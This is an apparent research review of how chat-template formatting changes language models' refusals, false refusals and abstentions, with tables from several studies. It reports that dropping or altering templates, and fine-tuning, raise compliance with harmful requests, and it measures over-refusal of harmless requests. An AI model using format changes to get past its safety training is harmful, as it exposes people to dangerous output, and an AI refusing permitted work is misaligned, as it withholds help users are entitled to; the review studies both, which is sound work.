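In published comparisons, models mostly refuse harmful requests less often when the prompt departs from the template, contrary to the first half of premise 4. No controlled comparison appears to exist for harmless requests, where more refusals would be a fault.

### Two refusal rates

A model should decline to help with a crime and should answer a question about cooking, so a single refusal rate mixes good behaviour with bad. Researchers therefore measure two rates:

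harmful-request refusal rate = harmful requests declined / harmful requests tested

false-refusal rate = harmless requests declined / harmless requests tested

Many papers report the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, instead of the refusal rate on those requests. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor comply. For example, the model may ramble or continue the user's message.

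A model can refuse nearly all harmful prompts but also fail to answer many harmless ones. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B refused 97% of the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard safety test, but answered only 69% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful prompts and answered 87% of the harmless ones.

A change of format could move the refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests in the same direction or in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The figures below are invented and assume normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the first row, scores average 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, and the threshold is 1.5.

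| Situation | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original format | 93% | 7% |
| Threshold raised to 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Averages moved to 1 and 2 | 69% | 31% |

In the second row, the new format makes the model less cautious, so it refuses fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. In the third row, the new format makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, so correct refusals fall while false refusals rise. A test that uses only harmful requests gives 69% in both cases and cannot show which change occurred.

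A model can refuse fewer unsafe prompts without refusing more safe ones. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained a model to produce special tokens that mark its reply as a refusal or an answer. Switching off the refusal token cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 90.5% to 63.5%, and refusals of safe prompts from 16.4% to 5.6%. The tokens are part of the reply, not the chat template.

### Harmful requests in five formats

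Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, a paper on distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Before distilling anything, they tested three ordinary instruct models on 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, with five prompts for each, or 1,600 in all. A classifier judged whether each reply carried out the request. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates in percent.

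| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.18 | 11.56 | 17.69 |
| Without start and end tokens | 16.38 | 15.69 | 32.44 |
| Without role markers | 22.31 | 17.81 | 48.75 |
| Plain instruction and response labels | 35.44 | 17.75 | 33.94 |
| Bare request | 35.69 | 14.50 | 32.13 |

Every departure from the template raised harmful compliance in every model. Plain labels also raised it on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, from 26.7% to 35.2% for Llama, from 16.0% to 19.9% for Gemma and from 36.3% to 44.9% for Qwen.

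Removing part of the template can raise compliance more than removing all of it. Qwen complied most often when only the role markers were missing, and its rate fell by more than 16 points when the rest of the template was removed too. Llama, by contrast, became steadily more compliant as more of the template was removed. Gemma changed least, and its rate rose by only about three points when it was given the bare request. A difference that small could be partly chance, because the 1,600 prompts are variations on 320 behaviours and so are not fully independent tests.

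The fall in refusals is inferred from compliance rates. The inference is safe for Llama, whose compliance rose by 23.5 points between the full template and the bare request. Refusals could have held steady only if at least 23.5% of the replies with the full template had been neither refusals nor compliance, which is unlikely for a model used as its developer intended. The inference is much weaker for Gemma with the bare request, where a three-point change in the share of such replies would be enough to explain the result without a fall in refusals.

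Budathoki and colleagues had the reverse problem in a side experiment. After they altered the internal activity of a distilled Llama model, its compliance on 40 harmful prompts fell from 35% to 20%. But nine of the 40 replies were repetitive or off topic, up from one before the change, and the judge had counted these as safe. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to incoherence rather than better refusals.

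The comparison also changes more than the delimiters. The bare request omits Qwen's default system message, which may account for some of Qwen's change.

### An older comparison with INST markers

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also tested their models before training them further. They wrote 400 direct harmful requests in four categories that tend to get past a model's safety training. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as compliance. The table shows the compliance rates for Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2.

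| Format | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer labels | 11.75 | 55.75 |
| Question inside INST markers | 2.75 | 50.00 |
| Alpaca labels | 16.25 | 49.75 |
| Alpaca labels inside INST markers | 4.75 | 43.00 |
| Question inside INST markers, with a safety message | 0.00 | 4.50 |

For Llama 2, leaving out the INST markers roughly quadrupled the rate with either kind of label. (Other tables in the same paper give the last Llama 2 figure as 0.75, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Mistral's differences of six or seven points go in the same direction, but with 400 requests they could be chance. Adding a safety message produced the lowest rate for both models, and for Mistral it had a much larger effect than the markers did.

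The choice of test can hide the effect. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, Llama 2 complied with at most one request (0.19%) in every format, so AdvBench results alone would suggest that its refusals did not depend on the markers.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found a change in the same direction when it replaced a trained assistant marker with a plain-text one. All of these models have at most seven billion parameters, and the released ones date from 2023 and 2024. Refusal rates could be quite different for larger or newer models. Customers of hosted models cannot normally run the comparison.

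### Signals at the assistant marker

One proposed reason for the fall in refusals is that the model computes whether to refuse at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, once it has processed the whole request.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked for such a dependence in six instruct models with up to nine billion parameters. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens. For each attention head, they measured how much weight the last token of the prompt gave to a region, which was either the request or the template tokens after it:

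shift = average weight on the region for harmful requests − average weight for harmless requests

Many heads moved weight from the request to the template tokens when the request was harmful. Attention alone does not show what causes a refusal, so the researchers also intervened. They ran a model on a harmful request but replaced its internal activity in one region with activity from a harmless request. The effect of the replacement was

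effect = P(model complies, with the replacement) − P(model complies, without it)

Replacing the activations at the template tokens changed the model's initial decision more than replacing those at the request tokens. The decision therefore depends largely on information collected at the template tokens.

The opening of the reply matters for a related reason. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each position k in the answer, it measured how far the two models' predictions diverged:

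divergence(k) = D_KL( p_trained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the request, y₁ and so on are the tokens of the answer, and D_KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Most of the divergence was in the first few tokens, where a trained model would typically write "I cannot" or "I apologize". Safety training had mainly changed the start of the reply, which comes immediately after the assistant's marker.

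Position may explain much of this. In these models, later tokens can be influenced by earlier ones but not the reverse, so whatever comes after a request will contain information about it. With a bare request, the last words might serve the same purpose. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Any-Depth Alignment* that the particular token also matters. They cut the replies in harmful and harmless conversations at 500 tokens and inserted the assistant's header after every 25 tokens. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the harmful conversations from the harmless ones, using the model's activity at either the inserted header or the last ordinary token.

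The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate with the header across several families of open-weight models, consistently better than with the last ordinary token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal, sometimes clearer than the end of the full header. The end-of-turn token also worked far better than a line break inserted in the same place, a difference that position alone would not produce.

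Inserting the header also often caused models that had already begun a harmful reply to stop and refuse. In most of the well-aligned models, it did so more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that it caused few additional refusals of harmless requests.

This explanation fits the results for Llama and Qwen, but it has two weaknesses. First, the signal that Zhang and colleagues measured grew clearer as the harmful reply got longer. Harmful and harmless cases still overlapped just before the reply began, which is when a model must either refuse or comply with a new request. Second, neither team removed the markers to see whether the decision would form elsewhere. Leong and colleagues found the dependence on template tokens in six models, including Gemma 2 2B, yet that model lost few of its refusals when Budathoki and colleagues removed the whole template.

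### Refusals from models without chat training

Refusals do not depend entirely on the trained markers, since base models also refuse some harmful instructions. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. These counts include only replies that begin with a common refusal phrase, so they may miss refusals worded differently.

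The prompts differed between models. Qwen's base model could handle the Qwen chat template, so it received the same prompt as its chat version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the Gemma template. It did better with a variant that added colons and replaced "model" with "assistant". LLaMA 1 received the "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels from Vicuna, a chat model built on it, but not Vicuna's system message.

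All these prompts present the reply as the words of an assistant or something close to it, and a refusal is a likely continuation of such text when the request is harmful. Models may have learned this pattern from other models' chat logs. Qwen's developers have described using synthetic and instruction data to pretrain later models, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. But LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests even though nearly all of its training data predates ChatGPT.

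LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and some of its replies under experimental steering said that it did not understand or could not help. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset and given no chat training, refused only 13% of harmful requests with plain role labels and often wrote nonsense. Adding Vicuna's system message, which describes an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers but does not mention safety, raised the refusal rate to 100%. Many of these refusals also said that the model did not understand or could not help.

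There is also evidence that chat training strengthens a refusal mechanism that base models already have. The researchers who tested the three base models found a direction in each chat model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding this direction to the base models raised their refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%, and could make them refuse harmless requests too. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but not in LLaMA 1, where the mechanism may be different.

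The assistant marker may be a strong signal in a chat model, but it can't fully explain refusals, because some tendency to refuse comes from pretraining and plain labels can bring it out. Removing the template should then make refusals of harmful requests less common but not eliminate them, which is consistent with the Llama and Qwen results. The bare request is a different case because it mentions no assistant, and the tests of base models did not include it.

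### Harmless requests

No controlled test shows that a missing or incorrect template raises or lowers false refusals. The tests needed to find out already exist, but researchers generally run them with the template in place.

XSTest is the best-known test of false refusals. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) describes it as 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe prompts resemble dangerous requests on the surface, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench is a larger test of the same kind. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the unmodified Gemma 2 9B refused 14% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), which studies how models respond when the same text is split into different tokens, comes about as close to the subject as any recent paper. It reports false-refusal rates of 6% to 7% for two of its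 training methods, but every reply for that test was sampled with the chat template.

The indirect evidence gives little support to premise 4. When Manacá received harmless questions in foreign formats, it rambled but did not refuse. Maczan found that instruct models gave fewer disclaimers about being a language model when the template was missing. The best evidence for the premise is Hewitt and colleagues' observation that base models sometimes refuse without good reason. An instruct model might do the same if it behaves more like a base model without its template. But Hewitt and colleagues used prompts with role markers and did not test an instruct model without them.

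Even a correct template could increase false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) took safety-training replies that explain a concern without any standard refusal phrase and added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each. The model trained on these replies refused more harmless requests than the model trained on the originals. The added phrase has nothing to do with safety, so the model seems to have linked a constant piece of text with refusing. Chat markers are constant in safety training too, but they also surround ordinary helpful replies, which should weaken any such link. The experiment changed the replies, not the prompts, so it only suggests that chat templates could have this effect.

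Running XSTest in both formats would require careful scoring. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a harmful-content classifier is unsuitable because it correctly labels a false refusal "safe" and so does not detect the refusal. The usual alternative is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". Earlier work cited in the paper found that this method agrees well with human judgment on instruct models' replies. However, it relies on the standard refusal wording that models learn in chat training, which base models do not reliably produce.

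Counting refusals by phrase matching could bias a comparison of templates. If a model without its template refused just as often but in less standard words, phrase matching would record a fall in refusals. *The Tokens Strike Back* scored the same replies with phrase matching and a trained classifier and got different refusal rates. It warns that stock refusal openings can drop more than refusals themselves do.

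A convincing test would give one model all 450 XSTest prompts with and without the chat template, keep any default system message in both versions, and sort the replies into answers, refusals and everything else. Including the unsafe prompts would show whether the model had become less cautious overall or worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Premise 4 requires a rise in refusals of safe prompts. XSTest has only 250 of these, so a rise of two or three percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The researcher should therefore sample several replies to each prompt and add a larger set such as OR-Bench.

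### The Llama 2 system prompt

Meta changed its recommended prompt for Llama 2 Chat to reduce false refusals, but it did not change the delimiters. It had released the model with a default system message that asked the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, listed kinds of content to avoid, and told it to explain what was wrong with a question that made no sense. After users complained of false refusals, Meta recommended removing this message as the default and kept it only as an example.

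Meta said that overly broad instructions to be cautious can cause false refusals, which is a claim about the text of the system message. It introduced the change in response to feedback on its "prompt template", which can mean either the wording or the markers. The same announcement repeated that the chat models require the special instruction strings, so a developer who followed the advice would have sent a prompt with no system message but with every INST marker.

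Meta's announcement reflected the company's belief about the effect but gave no before-and-after rates to show its size. Lyu and colleagues describe the change as trading safety for helpfulness. Their tests support the claim about safety, but they did not measure false refusals. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a similar safety message cut harmful compliance on the 400 direct requests from 27.25% to 0.75%. OpenAI's servers applied the template throughout, so the wording of a system message can have a very large effect on refusals even when the delimiters do not change.

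A good system message can also reduce false refusals and "preachy" language, according to *Suggested System Prompt*, a copy of Meta's documentation for Llama 4. The document offers a text that presents the model as a companionable conversationalist. Meta removed a cautious system message from another model, also to reduce false refusals. An engineer who drops the whole template to get fewer refusals may therefore be removing either a cautious or a relaxed message along with the markers, and cannot tell from the result whether the message or the markers made the difference.

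## "Unknown", missing and unusable answers

According to the second half of premise 4, a model is more likely to say that it does not know an answer when the prompt departs from its template. The evidence is thin and mixed. In the most relevant study, which tested small models from 2023 and 2024, one model abstained more often without the template, one less often, and one about as often. Many other results that look like abstention may be something else, because scoring programs often give several kinds of failed reply the same label.

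### Four kinds of non-answer

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and the model does not give one. The reply could be any of the following:

| Kind of non-answer | Example | What might produce an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "I don't know." | Telling the model that it has to answer |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that request." | Rewording the request |
| Unusable answer | A list of other geography questions | A different prompt format, or a better scoring program |
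| Truncated answer | Two sentences about Sydney that stop at the length limit | A higher limit |

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abstention from refusal by why the model doesn't answer. A model refuses when answering would be unsafe, even if it could answer, and abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for an answer, for instance because the evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead calls abstention "knowledge-aware refusal", so its refusal rate is an abstention rate in the terms used here.

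A reply may both abstain and answer, as when a model objects to a question's premise but answers it anyway. Lim and colleagues therefore had a language model record separately whether each reply abstained and whether it attempted an answer. They kept invalid replies in the total but did not count them as abstentions.

### One set of replies, several scores

In the following invented example, a model answers the same 1,000 questions in two formats.

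| Reply | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 400 |
| Wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Abstention | 60 | 60 |
| Refusal | 10 | 10 |
| Unusable | 20 | 180 |
| Truncated | 10 | 250 |

If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and u is the share with no answer, then

accuracy among answered questions = c / (1 − u)

Accuracy among usable answers is 0.72 / 0.90 = 80% for format A and 0.40 / 0.50 = 80% for format B. Overall accuracy is 72% for A and 40% for B. The model abstains on 6% of the questions in both formats, but if a program labels every non-answer "unknown", the measured abstention rate is 10% for A and 50% for B.

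The equal 80% figures do not prove that the model is equally capable in both formats, because the 500 questions it answered in format B may have been the easier ones. A fairer comparison would use only the questions it answered in both formats.

Researchers score non-answers in different ways. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes empty, refused and unreadable replies as one group, which would make the two formats in the example look equal. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also merges refusals with invalid replies, but it reports accuracy both without them and with each one counted as a failure. *QuickScope* (2026), which searches for questions that models find hard, counts timeouts and unreadable replies as correct so that the search does not favor questions that produce them. Applying that rule to every non-answer in the example gives 82%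 for format A and 90% for format B, which reverses the ranking.

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, labels any reply that its program cannot read "UNKNOWN" and counts it in the total but not as an error. Under this rule, format B would have an error rate of 10%, compared with 18% for format A. The label rarely mattered in *ScopeBench* because 17 of the 21 models had no unreadable replies. For the other four, a reader who saw only the "unknown" rate could easily mistake unreadable replies for abstentions.

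The share of unreadable replies varies widely between models and between tests. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in models' replies to multiple-choice questions. On an easy science test, it failed on 98.7% of replies from a 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it failed on 5.2% of replies on the same test and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro.

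Unusable replies can also be counted as wrong answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a cybersecurity model called Primus-Merged replied to 950 of 1,072 questions with an explanation or a copy of the options. The scoring program took the first option letter it found as the answer, and that letter could come from the first line of the copied list.

### Answering from retrieved documents

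*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) tested the base version of each model and the instruct version with and without its template. The task was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents and the model answers from them. The questions were 2,889 real search queries from Natural Questions and 11,313 quiz questions from TriviaQA. Each prompt contained one to ten Wikipedia passages.

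The model was instructed to extract the answer from the documents and to reply "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. Replies were limited to 15 tokens for Natural Questions and 50 for TriviaQA. A reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions in percent.

| Model | Documents | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
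| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 23.88 | 16.06 | 3.36 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 31.46 | 21.08 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 27.03 | 8.52 | 14.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 28.70 | 28.25 | 19.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 24.26 | 20.04 | 18.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 28.87 | 34.82 | 26.79 |

With one document, applying the template cut Llama 2 Chat from about 464 correct answers to 97. (The study also included Falcon 7B, whose instruct version has no fixed template.)

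These scores are a poor measure of what the models know. The single document contained the answer to only 25.02% of the questions, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would score about 25% and reply NO-RES to the rest. The Llama 3 base model could reach its score of 27.03% only by answering some questions from memory, so part of the base models' advantage comes from not following the instruction.

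Llama 2 Chat also knew more of the answers than its score of 3.36% indicates. When it answered from memory, with no documents but still with its template, it scored 13.12%, and adding a document cannot have removed that knowledge.

### Wordy replies and random text

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the low scores with templates to wordiness. Their example is a TriviaQA question about who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series. The base model correctly answered Burgess Meredith. Llama 2 Chat with its template began "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" and then named the wrong actor. An opening that long uses more than half of the 15-token limit on Natural Questions, so many replies there may have been cut off before or during the answer.

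This cannot be the whole explanation. The scoring accepts any reply that contains the answer, so a wordy reply should lose marks only if the token limit cuts it off. In a second task, the researchers raised the limit to 200 tokens, added a solved example and asked for a supporting passage. Given one document, Llama 2 Chat then scored 1.59% with its template and 18.41% without it. The researchers did not count how many replies were truncated, unusable or wrong.

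Llama 3 Instruct, by contrast, wrote random text when it had no template and fewer than four documents. Without the template, its accuracy on TriviaQA was 4.13% with one document and 4.44% with four, but rose to 51.90% with eight and 58.61% with ten. With the template, it scored 50.12% with ten documents. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that a longer input may override learned behaviour, but they did not test this. The random text is not abstention, but it is clear evidence that a missing template can make answers unusable, as premise 3 predicts.

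### How often the models replied NO-RES

The study measured abstention only on questions for which it was the right response:

NO-RES rate = NO-RES replies when the documents lack the answer / questions for which the documents lack the answer

Without its template, Llama 2 Chat replied NO-RES to 30.23% of such TriviaQA questions when it had one document. With its template, it rarely did so on either set of questions. Mistral, by contrast, abstained much more often with its template, up to 42.98% of the time on Natural Questions with one document. Llama 3 abstained at almost the same average rate with its template (34%) as without it (35.57%). Only Llama 2 behaved as premise 4 predicts, and the extra abstentions it made without its template were correct.

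In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the sentence about NO-RES and ran the questions again, which gives some idea of how many correct answers the models lost by abstaining. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, with one document.

| Model | Natural Questions, no template | Natural Questions, template | TriviaQA, no template | TriviaQA, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
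| Llama 2 7B Chat | 3.7 | 0.7 | 14.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Abstention explains almost none of Llama 2's drop in accuracy on Natural Questions. The chat template lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, and removing the option to abstain restored only 0.7 points.

The table also contains the best support for premise 4 in this study. In five of the six comparisons, the option to abstain reduced the number of correct answers more without the template than with it. But Mistral's differences are tiny, and on Natural Questions Llama 2 with its template failed so often for other reasons that removing the option could help little. Many of the answers recovered by removing it probably came from memory, in which case NO-RES had been the correct reply. The study does not report how often each model replied NO-RES when the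 answer was in the documents, which would settle the matter. Mistral did so at least once with a correct template, on a question about a Microsoft tool that the first document named.

### What permission to abstain does

Adding an option to abstain can greatly change models' answers even when the template stays the same. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models logic problems whose correct answer was always "True" or "False", then added "Unknown" as a third option. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. An unrelated word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

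When the researchers removed the option again, the models answered about 66% of the abandoned questions correctly, but guessing would score 50%. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is about 0.32. On this estimate, the models could answer roughly a third of the abandoned questions without guessing, so Ling and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the models could answer most of them.

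The effect was small on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options. It also depended on training. Among the smaller Gemma 4 models, the instruct versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions, but this gap mostly disappeared in the two largest models. If instruction training causes the difference, an instruct model without its chat template might well abstain less often, which would contradict premise 4. Ling and colleagues did not vary the chat template, so they did not test this.

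The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight current models answered science questions that included the correct answer among the options. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. Removing the correct option raised abstention by about five percentage points on average. A researcher who compares one model in its own template with another in a plain format could therefore find a large difference in "unknown" answers that has nothing to do with format.

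*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that often had no proper answer. A carefully written system message made models abstain more often, but fine-tuning for reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

### Blaming the format without testing it

An evaluator who gets many non-answers from Mixtral might suspect the INST markers, given Mistral AI's warning about the model's format, but *DailyDilemmas* shows why that inference needs a test. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) asked six models to choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether a guest should eat a disliked dish that a friend has cooked.

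Mixtral 8x7B avoided answering more often than the other models and tended to respond that the choice was challenging. After Chiu and colleagues added a firmer instruction that it must choose one of the actions, it answered 74.85% of the dilemmas, leaving about 342 without a choice. They attribute the avoidance to the model's implicit preferences about certain values and suspect, for example, that it avoided dilemmas about purity.

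Chiu and colleagues did not compare templates, so their experiment cannot show whether the format contributed. Two hints count against a broken template as the main cause. A reply that calls the choice challenging is a coherent response to the question, while a model with the wrong template more often rambles or echoes the user. Llama 2 70B also uses INST markers, and they do not report the same problem with it. These are only hints, because the two models differ in training and in the details of their formats.

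Attributing the non-answers to a model's values is also an inference. The dilemmas have no clear right answer, so a model might decline to choose because the question is hard, whatever its values. If values were the cause, non-answers should cluster in certain topics when the format is held constant, whereas if the format were the cause, changing it should alter the rate on the same dilemmas. Both could be true, since a template might mainly affect replies on sensitive topics.

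Even an experiment that changes the conversation can fail to show what caused a change in abstention. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models an earlier claim along with neutral evidence. When the claim came from an insistent user, abstention by gpt-oss was 41.3 points higher than with no claim. When it came from a confident assistant message, some models abstained less. The wording changed along with the speaker, and the insistent user asked for confirmation, so the role marker may have had no effect.

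### Confidence with and without the template

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 22,267 factual questions with different templates. It counted confident errors but not abstentions. A confident error was a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95, measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its reply.

| Model | Base, plain examples | Instruct, plain question | Instruct, chat template |
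|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The instruct models made far fewer confident errors without the template. This may not mean that they abstained more often, because a model can easily give an answer in which it has little confidence. The study did not measure whether the models abstained when their confidence was low.

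Huang and colleagues' counts do not clearly support their conclusion that changes to the model's parameters, rather than the template, account for most of the confident errors. For Llama 3, switching from the base to the instruct model added 90 such errors, and switching to the chat format added 529. For Qwen3, the figures were 286 and 546. Only for Mistral did switching to the instruct model add slightly more errors than switching to the chat format, at 801 and 766.

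It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the template itself. The chat version told the model to answer concisely with only a name, while the plain version contained just the question between "Q:" and "A:". A longer reply can lower the average probability even if the model is equally sure of the fact. The paper's accuracy figures for the Mistral base model also call for caution, because the overall figure (52.3%) is higher than the figures for both sets that make up the total (28.5% and 45.1%).

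In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers told Llama 3 8B Instruct to say that it did not know if it was at all uncertain. This removed 5.6% of the confident errors, but the model kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore cause many unnecessary abstentions.

### A test that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would give one model the same questions in every combination of four conditions:

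| Condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Full chat template | Same text with no delimiters |
| System message | Included | Left out |
| Length limit | 50 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Permission to abstain | "Say 'unknown' if you do not know" | "You must give an answer" |

This makes 16 versions of each question. In the versions without delimiters, the system message would appear as plain text at the top. The researcher would need an open-weight model.

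The questions should be open-ended with short answers, which are hard to guess. Most should be answerable, but a separate group should be unanswerable, so that unnecessary abstentions can be distinguished from correct ones. Each reply would go into one of six categories: correct, wrong, abstention, refusal, unusable or truncated. A language model could sort the replies if people checked a sample without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The total would include all six categories.

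For the answerable questions, the quantity of interest is

effect on abstention = abstention rate without the template − abstention rate with the template

with the other three conditions held fixed. Premise 4 predicts a positive number when the model has permission to abstain, and the number should stay positive under the higher length limit. If only unusable replies increase, the model has lost track of the task. If the difference between formats disappears when replies can be longer, the limit was responsible.

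A thousand questions would be enough to detect a modest effect if each is asked both with and without the template. For example, if the model abstains on 50 questions only without the template and on 20 others only with it, its abstention rate is 3 percentage points lower with the template, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.6 points.

Pan and colleagues study abstention by letting a model decline questions, then asking it the declined questions again and requiring an answer. Adding this second step in both formats would show whether the additional abstentions concerned facts that the model could state. The second attempt should use the same format as the first, because changing the format could itself restore the answer.

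The experiment should also include several wordings. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, asked each of their moral questions in six forms to find out whether a model was uncertain about the question or merely sensitive to its wording. Their measure compares the distribution of choices for each form z, written p_z, with the average distribution p̄ over the set of forms Z:

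consistency = 1 − (1/|Z|) · Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

KL measures how much two distributions differ. The same formula works if the forms are prompt formats and the choices are the six kinds of reply. A model that always answers with the template and always abstains without it would have the same average as a model that abstains half the time in both formats. The first would have low consistency because the format determines its behaviour, while the second would have perfect consistency.

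## How later training in another format changes behaviour

People who download an instruct model often train it further for their own purposes, such as solving mathematics problems or answering patients' questions. They can format the new examples the way the developer did or use a different format. Their choice can change how the model behaves under its original template, including which requests it refuses.

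### Harmless training that weakens safety

Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can make a model less safe. Lyu and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that the format of that data affects safety. To test it, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in five formats, three times each, and evaluated each resulting model in all five. The table gives the percentage of their 400 harmful requests that the model carried out and its accuracy on GSM8K. All the tests shown used INST markers, with or without a safety message.

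| Format in fine-tuning | Harmful compliance, no safety message | Harmful compliance, safety message | Maths, no safety message | Maths, safety message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75 | 0.00 | 20.32 | 6.52 |
| Question and answer labels | 7.83 | 0.42 | 31.94 | 23.76 |
| Alpaca labels | 4.92 | 0.08 | 21.31 | 23.98 |
| INST markers | 11.00 | 1.08 | 33.39 | 30.00 |
| INST markers and safety message | 6.83 | 18.08 | 31.59 | 33.51 |

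Models are usually trained and deployed in the same format. In both test formats, this practice produced the highest harmful compliance. The safety message gave no protection when it was present in both fine-tuning and testing. Compliance rose from 0% to 18.08%, which was higher than when the message was absent from both.

Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety message out of fine-tuning and adding it at deployment, a rule they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". In the table, following the rule with INST markers cut harmful compliance from 18.08% to 1.08%, while maths accuracy fell only from 33.51% to 30.00%.

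The rule concerns the text of the system message, since the INST markers can stay in place throughout. The rows for plain labels show what happens when the delimiters also change. After training with question and answer labels, the model kept most of its gain in mathematics when it was tested with INST markers again. After training with Alpaca labels, it kept almost none of the gain. It answered 21.31% correctly with INST markers, against 20.32% before training, although it answered 33.99% correctly in the Alpaca format. Neither training format has INST markers, so how much learning carries over depends on more than whether the markers are present.

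Fine-tuning also made the model less safe in formats not used in the fine-tuning. After training with INST markers, compliance with harmful requests written with question and answer labels rose from 11.75% to 34.08%, a larger increase than with INST markers. A user who leaves out the template may therefore get a much less safe model after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning used the correct template.

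### How far the rule holds

Adding the safety message only at deployment also worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on GSM8K with the message in both stages raised harmful compliance from 0.75% to 27.00%. When the message was used only at deployment, compliance was 4.50% and accuracy was nearly the same (72.40% against 73.09%). The two setups differed only in the wording of the prompt. Without a safety message in either stage, compliance fell slightly, from 27.25% to 22.75%, so training and testing in the same format does not always make a model less safe.

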